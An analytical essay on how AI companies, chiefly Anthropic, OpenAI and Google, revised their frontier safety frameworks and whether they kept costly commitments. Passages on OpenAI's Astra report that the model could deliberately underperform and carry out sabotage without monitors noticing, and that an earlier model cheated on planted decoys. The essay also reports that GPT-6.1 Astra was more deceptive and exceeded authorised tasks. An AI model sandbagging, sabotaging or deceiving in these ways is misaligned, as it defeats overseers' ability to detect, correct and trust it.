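In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold in two. The lower threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper one covered a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic had originally said that crossing the single threshold could require ASL-4 security or higher. After the split, the lower threshold required only ASL-3 security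 and a written case that the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

In the clearest example of a requirement loosened just before it applied, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, in version 2.2 of its framework. The standard required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by a wide range of attackers, and had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time.

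Anthropic called this a minor revision and made it by amending a footnote. It argued that the danger from ASL-3 models comes from large numbers of people using them without safeguards, and that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to this. It added that few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, it expected the main danger to be sabotage by the AI system, which doesn't require theft.

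The argument has some force, but an insider who posted a stolen model online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded copy. The timing is also awkward, because if Anthropic could not yet guard against these insiders, the change let it release a model that the old wording would have obliged it to hold back. The company may have noticed the problem only when it examined the standard closely before first applying it. That would explain why the change came that week, but Anthropic would still have relaxed the requirement when it came due.

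### What version 3.0 removed

Models next approached the lower threshold for AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But the company wrote that ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the previous version.

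Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0, which replaced that threshold with a much higher one for AI research. A model would reach the new threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A separate category, for AI systems with the access and ability to carry out serious sabotage, covered some of the gap between the two thresholds. Anthropic committed to describing the risk from these systems in its reports. The requirement to make a strong argument that the risk was under control became a recommendation for the whole industry, although Anthropic expected to meet it.

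Anthropic also replaced its unconditional commitment to pause with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed to contain the risk. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that its risks are contained, Anthropic will match them, and will delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

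None of these covers the most obvious case, in which Anthropic has a dangerous model and a less careful rival is close behind. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to stop in that case unless it invoked its escape clause. Under version 3.0, it may continue by default and has to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that all its rivals are safe. Uncertainty about competitors, which used to favor stopping, therefore now leaves the company free to continue.

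The two columns of the new policy differ on security. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models. The fourth, SL4, should withstand most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers, and the fifth, SL5, should withstand their top-priority operations. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support create new kinds of biological weapons. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones to more kinds of use, and to share what it learns about the threats with policymakers.

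Anthropic kept some firm commitments, including one to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what anyone else does. It had already built these protections by the time it wrote version 3.0, so the commitment mostly prevents it from weakening them.

### What version 3.0 added

The main addition was the Risk Report, in which Anthropic must describe how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Older reports had concentrated on what models could do. The company must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, along with the chief executive and the officer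 responsible for the policy. The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

This requirement could constrain a company because executives may hesitate to sign a public document stating that their product raises the odds of a catastrophe. But once they sign it, nothing else in the policy stops the release.

Version 3.0 also introduced review by outside organizations, which can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and whose staff can't have family or romantic relationships with anyone there. Reviewers get a version of the report with almost no redactions and may publish their criticisms. The review is compulsory only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable, and its own officers, board or trust decide whether the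 redactions are that heavy.

The other addition was the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic has mostly met but can change. Overall, the company replaced commitments to act with commitments to disclose. It also deliberately gave up some specificity by asking for a strong argument instead of listing required controls, an approach it had found "overly rigid" for future models. It concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

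### The versions since February

Anthropic published four more versions by July 2026. In April, it rewrote the AI research threshold because readers had found it ambiguous. "Doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the growth of AI capabilities. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the second meaning. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

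This made the threshold much clearer, but also harder to reach than under the other reading, because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. Anthropic said the new wording did not significantly change the policy. It also added a second way to reach the threshold, which models would meet if they could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost.

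By version 3.4, the threshold had again become harder to reach. In April, Anthropic had set it at double the pace of progress it would expect if AI were not contributing much to the research. In the July text, progress must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. If progress would normally be 10 points a year on some index but once ran at 14 for that long, the threshold would rise from 20 points to 28. The acceleration must also look "likely" to lead to more acceleration, where previously it was enough that it "could". Both changes guard against mistaking an ordinary burst of progress for automation. They also delay the point at which outside review could become automatic, because Anthropic uses this threshold to define a highly capable model.

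The biological weapons threshold became harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In February, it covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of attackers cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, a model has had to be able to substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world, which is a more demanding and more exact test of capability. But the potential harm now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

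Oversight mostly got stronger. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review at any time and to veto the choice of reviewers. This partly fixes the weakness in the original review clause, since the trust can now request a review even if Anthropic hasn't judged a model to be highly capable. By July, Anthropic had also promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports. But it now guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees, whereas in February it had promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance.

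| Version | Stricter | Looser | Clearer or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI research threshold, new reports, outside expert input | Wider escape clause, longer testing interval, no sixfold margin, autonomy threshold made a checkpoint, some ASL-2 security and advance definition of ASL-4 dropped | "ASL" refers only to safeguards, arguments replace fixed tests |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Threshold for help to state weapons programs | Less security for the lower AI research threshold | More detail on required safeguards |
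| 2.2 (May 2025) | | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Risk Reports, Roadmap, outside review | Pause commitment made conditional on rivals, higher security levels made recommendations, lower AI research threshold dropped | |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | | | AI research threshold defined, freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | More power for the trust | | |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | | | Biological weapons threshold |
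| 3.4 (July 2026) | Every redaction disclosed | Higher AI research threshold, full reports guaranteed to fewer staff | |

The table places the last changes under version 3.4, although Anthropic may have made some of the smaller ones slightly earlier.

The columns contain similar numbers of changes, but most of the looser ones affect clauses that could delay a model or require expensive security, while most of the stricter ones concern reports and oversight. The two exceptions among the stricter changes are thresholds that Anthropic added in 2024 and 2025, when its models were still some way from reaching them, and it later reduced what both required. These differences weaken the case, based on the counts alone, that Anthropic was learning and not evading.

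Anthropic gave a technical reason for nearly every clause it loosened, and several of the reasons are good. But if the revisions reflected only what the company had learned, it should sometimes have found that a burdensome requirement was too weak and strengthened it. Such changes are hard to find in the log.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has revised its framework less often. Under the first version, from December 2023, its Preparedness team was to test models and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The company rated each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower.

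OpenAI's old and new release rules are fairly close, although the April 2025 version looked like a large retreat. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium. That contrast is somewhat misleading because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards brought the rating down to medium. In the new version, "High" describes the model's abilities before safeguards. The new rule is less precise, since "medium" had a written definition and the new phrase, "sufficiently minimize", does not. OpenAI nevertheless promised "stronger requirements" on this point in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

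Two other changes plainly loosened the framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from it and, according to Fortune, planned to deal with persuasion by restricting political uses in its terms of service and watching for violations. It also added the escape clause about rivals' releases, which had no equivalent in 2023. Fortune described this as a willingness to release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, but OpenAI could do so only if it also met the clause's other conditions.

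OpenAI's clause is narrower than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0. OpenAI can invoke it only after a rival has released a dangerous model, while Anthropic could act if a rival was about to reach the threshold. Neither company let an outsider decide whether the conditions held.

The 2025 version was stricter about an important risk, the use of misaligned models inside the company. AI Lab Watch noted that it features this risk prominently, while the first version had covered it in one sentence. However, OpenAI also narrowed the kinds of danger it would track. Zvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A danger that develops slowly, or that nobody knows how to measure, could fall outside the framework.

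In August 2026, OpenAI announced what will be the second rewrite of its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text, so its final direction is unknown.

OpenAI's statements so far suggest that its rules for training will become stricter. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out plans to cover training and deployment in one framework, and described new monitoring that the company had already introduced. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity by a model in training. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. These limits are much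 more exact than anything about safeguards in the 2025 framework.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases, the detailed arguments that aviation and nuclear companies use, an "aspirational north star". It said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. Until it finishes that framework, OpenAI can relax the practices without having to revise one.

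On September 1, two weeks after announcing the rewrite of its framework, OpenAI rated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing version. Astra was the first model to receive that rating. The simplest way to evade it would have been to finish the rewrite first and move the threshold. Instead, OpenAI accepted the stricter classification and, around the same time, slowed some of its training. The rewrite may still loosen what a Critical rating requires.

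### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's revisions followed a similar course. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, the company said that if a model came near a critical capability level before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from crossing that level without them. In February 2025, it added recommended security levels for each capability and a more rigorous process for approving releases, but said it might not adopt these measures unless other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later and drew far more criticism, perhaps because its original promise had been more emphatic.

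In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation, an area OpenAI had removed from its framework five months earlier. It also extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models. So all three companies made their most demanding commitments depend more on what their rivals do, but each also made some other part of its framework stricter.

### The dispute over version 3.0

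The argument about these revisions has centered on Anthropic, which had made the firmest promise. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic said it made the change because its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had become hostile to regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels.

There is good evidence that Anthropic could not tell clearly whether its models had reached the thresholds. The thresholds in its original policy looked exact, but nobody knew how to measure them exactly. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models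 are available by the time they finish.

The argument that the safeguards were impossible is weaker. Anthropic illustrated it with RAND's view that SL5 security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But in version 3.0, Anthropic estimates that its next thresholds require roughly SL4 security. The company may be right that SL4 is also unachievable at a tolerable cost, or that it would eventually need SL5, but the RAND quotation doesn't establish either.

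Competition doesn't fully explain the change either. Version 2.2 already had an escape clause in case a reckless rival made Anthropic's restraint pointless. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that no company had yet paused while less careful rivals moved ahead. It could have waited and used the clause if that happened. Its best reply is probably that a promise with such a broad exception already seemed firmer than it was, and that rewriting it in advance was more honest than invoking the exception in the middle of a race.

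Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has defended the change with a different argument. He says strict thresholds created pressure to declare that models lacked the dangerous capability. If crossing a threshold would halt a valuable product, everyone who interprets an unclear test has a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. This could distort the company's understanding of its own models, which is arguably worse than a weaker promise.

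The theory predicts the pressure he describes when a commitment is strict and the company judges itself, but Anthropic's record only partly supports him. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though it couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold. It later described their cost as reasonable, so it may have been under little pressure to withhold them. In February 2026, it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold, while admitting how subjective the decision was. The pressure may have been low here too, because crossing the threshold would mainly have required a written case about misalignment, and Anthropic published a report on much the same subject that day. The pressure should have been greatest at the thresholds that required ASL-4 security, but Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had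 to make a decision about them.

Even if Karnofsky is right about the pressure, Anthropic could have relieved it without weakening the promise, by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 also leaves some of the pressure in place. The company's judgment that a model is "highly capable" still affects whether it must delay or submit to outside review, and Anthropic raised that threshold within five months.

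Critics of the change mainly object that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy to outsiders as binding, and that a promise a company can rewrite is no commitment at all. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a "living document".

The texts support the critics on the first point. Version 2.1 opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and version 2.2 opened similarly. The summary of version 2.0 is even stronger evidence, because in it Anthropic presented the new flexibility as compatible with "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without such safeguards. A careful reader would have expected the tests, levels and procedures to change, but this commitment to stay.

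The second objection goes too far. A promise that a company can rewrite still binds it as long as rewriting the promise would hurt the company more than keeping it. Anthropic says it developed its filters for blocking help with weapons to meet the ASL-3 standard. If so, the policy made it do something expensive for at least two years. But the critics are right that such a promise has a limit. It holds only while compliance hurts the company less than an awkward announcement and some bad publicity would, and a pause in the middle of a race would hurt it far more than that.

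GovAI is more sympathetic, preferring that a company be candid about what it will do rather than make promises it would not keep. Version 3.0 is fairly candid in this sense. Anthropic states outright that it can't commit to the safeguards it thinks the industry needs, and it must report where its own fall short. This is more useful to a legislator than a pledge the company privately expects to abandon. The smaller revisions were less candid, particularly the May 2025 footnote and the removal of a security promise, which was presented as a clarification.

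GovAI's preference also depends on the assumption that Anthropic would have broken the old promise, which nobody can know. Even if the promise had only a moderate chance of surviving, it may have had value, because employees who wanted to stop a release could cite it. Under the current text, they would first have to show that Anthropic was well ahead of its competitors, or that all of them were being careful.

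## What companies did when keeping a commitment was costly

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before it had to keep it, but AI companies have faced other decisions in which caution meant delaying a model, losing a contract or paying for expensive safeguards. Some of these decisions followed from a written commitment, and others went beyond what the company had promised.

### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

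Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could release a model only if the model was far enough below every capability threshold for the existing ASL-2 safeguards to be adequate, or if the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. In May 2025, Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold for biological weapons. It hadn't shown that the model had crossed the threshold either, but it could not release the model with ASL-2 safeguards while this was uncertain.

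Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with filters that block help with such weapons, and with tighter security around the model's weights. The filters use computing power that the company could otherwise sell. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* paper from early 2025, a prototype raised the cost of running a model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. The filters on Opus 4 may have been cheaper, and Anthropic has since called the cost reasonable.

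Anthropic might have done something similar without a policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled in a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. Anthropic had no safety framework then.

General caution explains the details less well. Anthropic built the protections that its ASL-3 standard called for and activated them for the first model for which it couldn't rule out the need. According to AI News, the company counts the faster development of these safeguards among the policy's three main results. It has an interest in saying so, but the timing is consistent with the claim. This is probably the best evidence that a detailed framework has made an AI company spend money it would otherwise have spent later or not at all. The evidence is weaker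 on security, because eight days before the release Anthropic had narrowed that part of the standard by excluding more insiders from the threats it covers.

### OpenAI's Astra model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. A Critical rating would trigger the pause commitment in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

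OpenAI acted before it had to, since it hadn't yet decided that Astra was Critical. It drew up stricter security requirements, such as isolated testing environments and encrypted model weights, and paused only the Astra work that didn't meet them. This arguably complied with the framework, which required a halt to development only until OpenAI had specified its safeguards. However, OpenAI wrote the requirements while it was deciding what to pause, so outsiders had no earlier text to compare them with. It described them in blog posts instead of adding them to the framework.

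OpenAI wrote on August 18 that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company moved safety research to those systems first and kept a large training run on hold until August 28. The new monitoring also added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

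The framework can't explain all of this. OpenAI dates the two-week pause from a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and that incident would probably have led OpenAI to tighten its controls even without a framework. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry attributed recent training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to an open letter that both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication. OpenAI tied narrower measures specifically to its August 7 finding, mainly pausing Astra work that fell short of the new requirements and monitoring Astra whenever anyone ran it with tools.

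On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. One way for a model to reach that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's main examples were that Astra had broken out of one browser's protections and gained full control of one operating system. Astra had also found two unknown flaws during a benchmark test. OpenAI could have argued that this wasn't "many", or asked for more tests, but it accepted the stricter reading even though it knew that this would bring extra requirements.

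The requirement for safeguards was much easier to satisfy. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety measures. By the time OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it had decided that the safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

OpenAI had improved the model considerably in that time. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted decoys that would let them cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

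But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI pushed it to evade detection, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI considered the release acceptable partly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the older model when nobody told it to evade anything. That may be a good reason, but the framework required only safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so critics could not point to a requirement OpenAI failed to meet. The exact threshold seems to have constrained the company more than the vague standard that followed from it.

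### Anthropic's AI research threshold

In a filing for its stock market listing dated November 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met its own threshold for AI research, four months after making that threshold harder to reach. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier drafts. On October 26, Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened.

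The day before that declaration, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the policy covers a doubling of the pace of progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expected progress makes the threshold stricter, because faster progress can be observed only after the research that caused it. It also makes the decision hard to check, because Anthropic has mostly not published the forecasts behind it. Zinner noted that Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

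The declaration obliged Anthropic to do fairly little. For this threshold, Anthropic plans five measures:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- complete records of critical AI development work, with AI systems searching them for problems
- systematic tests of Claude's behavior and tendencies
- internal red-teaming that finds more jailbreaks than its bug bounty does
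- risk reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic had already met the red-teaming goal in October. None of the other measures requires the company to stop training or hold back a model until the work is complete.

The stronger duty to delay development applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. Amodei wrote later that month that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could hardly claim such a lead. Under version 2.2 of the policy, a similar finding would have required Anthropic to provide at least ASL-4 security, or to pause if it couldn't.

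Even the duty to get an outside review is somewhat uncertain, because it depends partly on whether a report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. Anthropic based its determination on future models, so it could argue that no existing model qualifies. But its list of planned measures also includes outside review, without that condition, and it was already working with outside evaluators, so it would be surprising if it used this argument to avoid a review.

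Securities law may explain the disclosure better than the policy does. A company that sells shares can be sued for hiding an important risk from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. METR had also just published its view that the threshold might have been crossed by July, which would have made silence awkward.

The episode gives some support to Karnofsky's argument that companies judge their models more honestly when less depends on the answer. Anthropic declared this threshold met while the evidence was still uncertain, but only when doing so no longer threatened a product. However, a declaration that leads to so few burdensome actions is also less useful to everyone else.

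### Delays that no published threshold required

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, although no published threshold clearly required it to. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

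The *Preparedness Framework* sets no minimum score on alignment tests. It does require safeguards against misalignment for highly capable models, so OpenAI's staff could have argued that GPT-6.1 failed that requirement. But someone determined to release the model could probably have argued the opposite. An internal standard seems to have stopped the release. In August, OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, but it did not publish how much evidence would be enough.

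OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve the model. Businesses don't want an AI agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and the company had released the first Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new product to sell. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, which suggests that OpenAI lost a month or two of progress and the money it had spent training the shelved model. It still accepted those losses because of a rule that outsiders could not have held it to.

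Anthropic's delay of its next training run is a similar case. On November 30, the company announced further voluntary steps to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted Amodei on two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't good enough, and had limited the use of one model inside the company while it strengthened its monitoring.

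Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do, which might have required a delay here. In its current policy, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases like this one, so it accepted a delay that the policy didn't require.

It is hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers, on top of dozens it had moved in earlier months. Investors didn't seem alarmed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company's shares were up about 8% in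 early trading that day, although they had dipped below their initial price the week before and may have been recovering anyway.

Several things besides the policy could explain the delay. Amodei presented the delay as a demonstration of the law he wants Congress to pass, and he hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's practices to compete for staff and customers. Anthropic also had a practical reason to stop and improve security, since its staff had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The policy may have contributed, because the extra work on security and monitoring resembles what Anthropic had planned for its AI research threshold. However, nothing in the policy ties that work to a training delay.

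Amodei also announced a new promise that is short and fairly exact. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model in research on more capable successors, so that each model doesn't immediately speed up work on the next. The waiting period is an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it. Amodei recommends an industry rule of 60 to 90 days, roughly five times as long as the wait Anthropic promised.

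Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He compared it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. If, for the sake of argument, there were six more generations of Claude once AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, he noted, the waiting periods would total only 84 days.

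His objection is about strictness, and it seems right if the danger is as close as he believes. But as a commitment, the waiting period has some advantages over much longer texts, because it includes a number and doesn't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and which research is "aimed at" improving capabilities. Outsiders couldn't normally observe either, but Johnson reported that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" to the company's models, which might let them notice a violation. The promise is too new to have a record of being kept or broken.

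In the same essay, Amodei made a much stricter promise, in brackets, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He gave no test for deciding this, so the promise depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced by Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record supports its approach. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances.

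### Google's weapons pledge

In one sentence of its 2018 AI Principles, Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". This is fairly specific for a brief principle, although "principal purpose" allows systems that help the military in several ways.

Google decided to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, before it published the pledge that people often associate with the withdrawal. Thousands of employees had signed a letter against the project that spring, and some had resigned. Google told staff on June 1 that it would not renew the contract, and it published the principles on June 7. The protest is the most likely cause of both the withdrawal and the principles.

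Google made its first expensive decision under the pledge that October, when it chose not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have. The lack of certifications alone might have kept it from bidding.

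The cost was also much smaller than $10 billion, because most observers expected Amazon to win. If Google had a 5% chance, it gave up an expected $500 million in revenue and less in profit. The pledge also didn't clearly require Google to stay out. The principal purpose of most cloud computing isn't to injure people, and Google had said when it published the principles that it would keep working with the military in other areas.

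In December 2022, with the pledge still in place, Google accepted a share of JEDI's successor, a contract worth up to $9 billion that it split with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Either the certifications had been the main obstacle in 2018, or Google had begun to interpret the pledge more narrowly. The wording is consistent with both explanations, so it is difficult to call the 2022 contract a violation.

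Google removed the pledge in February 2025, along with the rest of its list of applications it would not pursue. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the change by pointing to global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but do not rule out any particular use.

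The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, longer than any version of a detailed AI safety framework. It probably discouraged some military work in that time, but its effect is hard to measure because Google may have turned down contracts that the public never heard about, and may have had other reasons for doing so. Google removed the pledge with a single blog post and faced criticism, but nothing like the revolt over Maven. This fits the cost model, since a brief promise that outsiders can understand may be awkward to break openly but easy to revise once the people who demanded it have lost influence.

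### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to give up two briefly stated limits on the military's use of Claude: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, wanted to be able to use the model for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to cancel the contract and designate the company a supply chain risk, which would restrict how military contractors could use its products.

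Amodei refused the day before the deadline, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic sued in March. Its chief financial officer told the court that the government's actions could cut its revenue that year by billions of dollars. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

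This is the clearest example of a company keeping a commitment despite serious and immediate consequences. Both limits were short, and they were specific enough that everyone understood what Anthropic was refusing, although people could still argue over what makes surveillance "mass" or a weapon "fully" autonomous. OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the deadline, said it had the same concerns about both uses. But it accepted a contract that allowed all lawful purposes and relied partly on existing law to rule those uses out. That arrangement leaves more to interpretation, and it avoided a similar confrontation.

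Anthropic also benefited from refusing. Its Claude app rose to first place in Apple's American download chart that weekend, and many of its employees, along with some at rival companies, supported the decision. Giving in would have been very public, and staff who had joined because of the company's reputation for caution might have left. Amodei also said that, as far as he knew, the two limits had not hindered the military's use of Claude up to then. If so, keeping them had done the company almost no harm until the Pentagon demanded their removal, and the company may not have expected the government to carry out its threats in full.

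Anthropic had published version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, three days before the deadline. In a single week, it gave up the strictest promise in a long framework and kept two brief limits under severe pressure. An indefinite pause in training would have threatened the whole company, while the two limits affected only certain uses by certain customers, so the contrast doesn't show that brief promises are stronger. The way each decision came about may also have mattered, because Anthropic could revise the pause commitment on its own schedule and with its own explanation, but could have dropped the limits only by visibly giving in to someone else.

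### Comparing the cases

The table includes Anthropic's pause commitment for comparison.

| Case | Kind of text | Did the text require the costly action? | Did the commitment hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4 safeguards (2025) | Detailed | Yes | Yes, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
| OpenAI: Astra (August and September 2026) | Detailed | Yes, once the model was Critical | Mostly, with OpenAI deciding what counted as a halt and as sufficient |
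| Anthropic: AI research threshold (November 2026) | Detailed | It required little costly action | So far |
| Anthropic: pause commitment | Detailed | Anthropic never had to apply it | No, made conditional in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Internal standard | Not clearly | No published commitment to test |
| Anthropic: training delay (November 2026) | Detailed, but optional on this point | No | No firm commitment to test |
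| Anthropic: 14-day waiting period | Brief | Yes, for each new frontier model | Too early to tell |
| Google: Project Maven (2018) | None yet | No | No commitment to test |
| Google: JEDI (2018) | Brief | Not clearly | Yes, though Google had another reason |
| Google: weapons pledge as a whole | Brief | Only for some contracts | Until Google removed it in 2025 |
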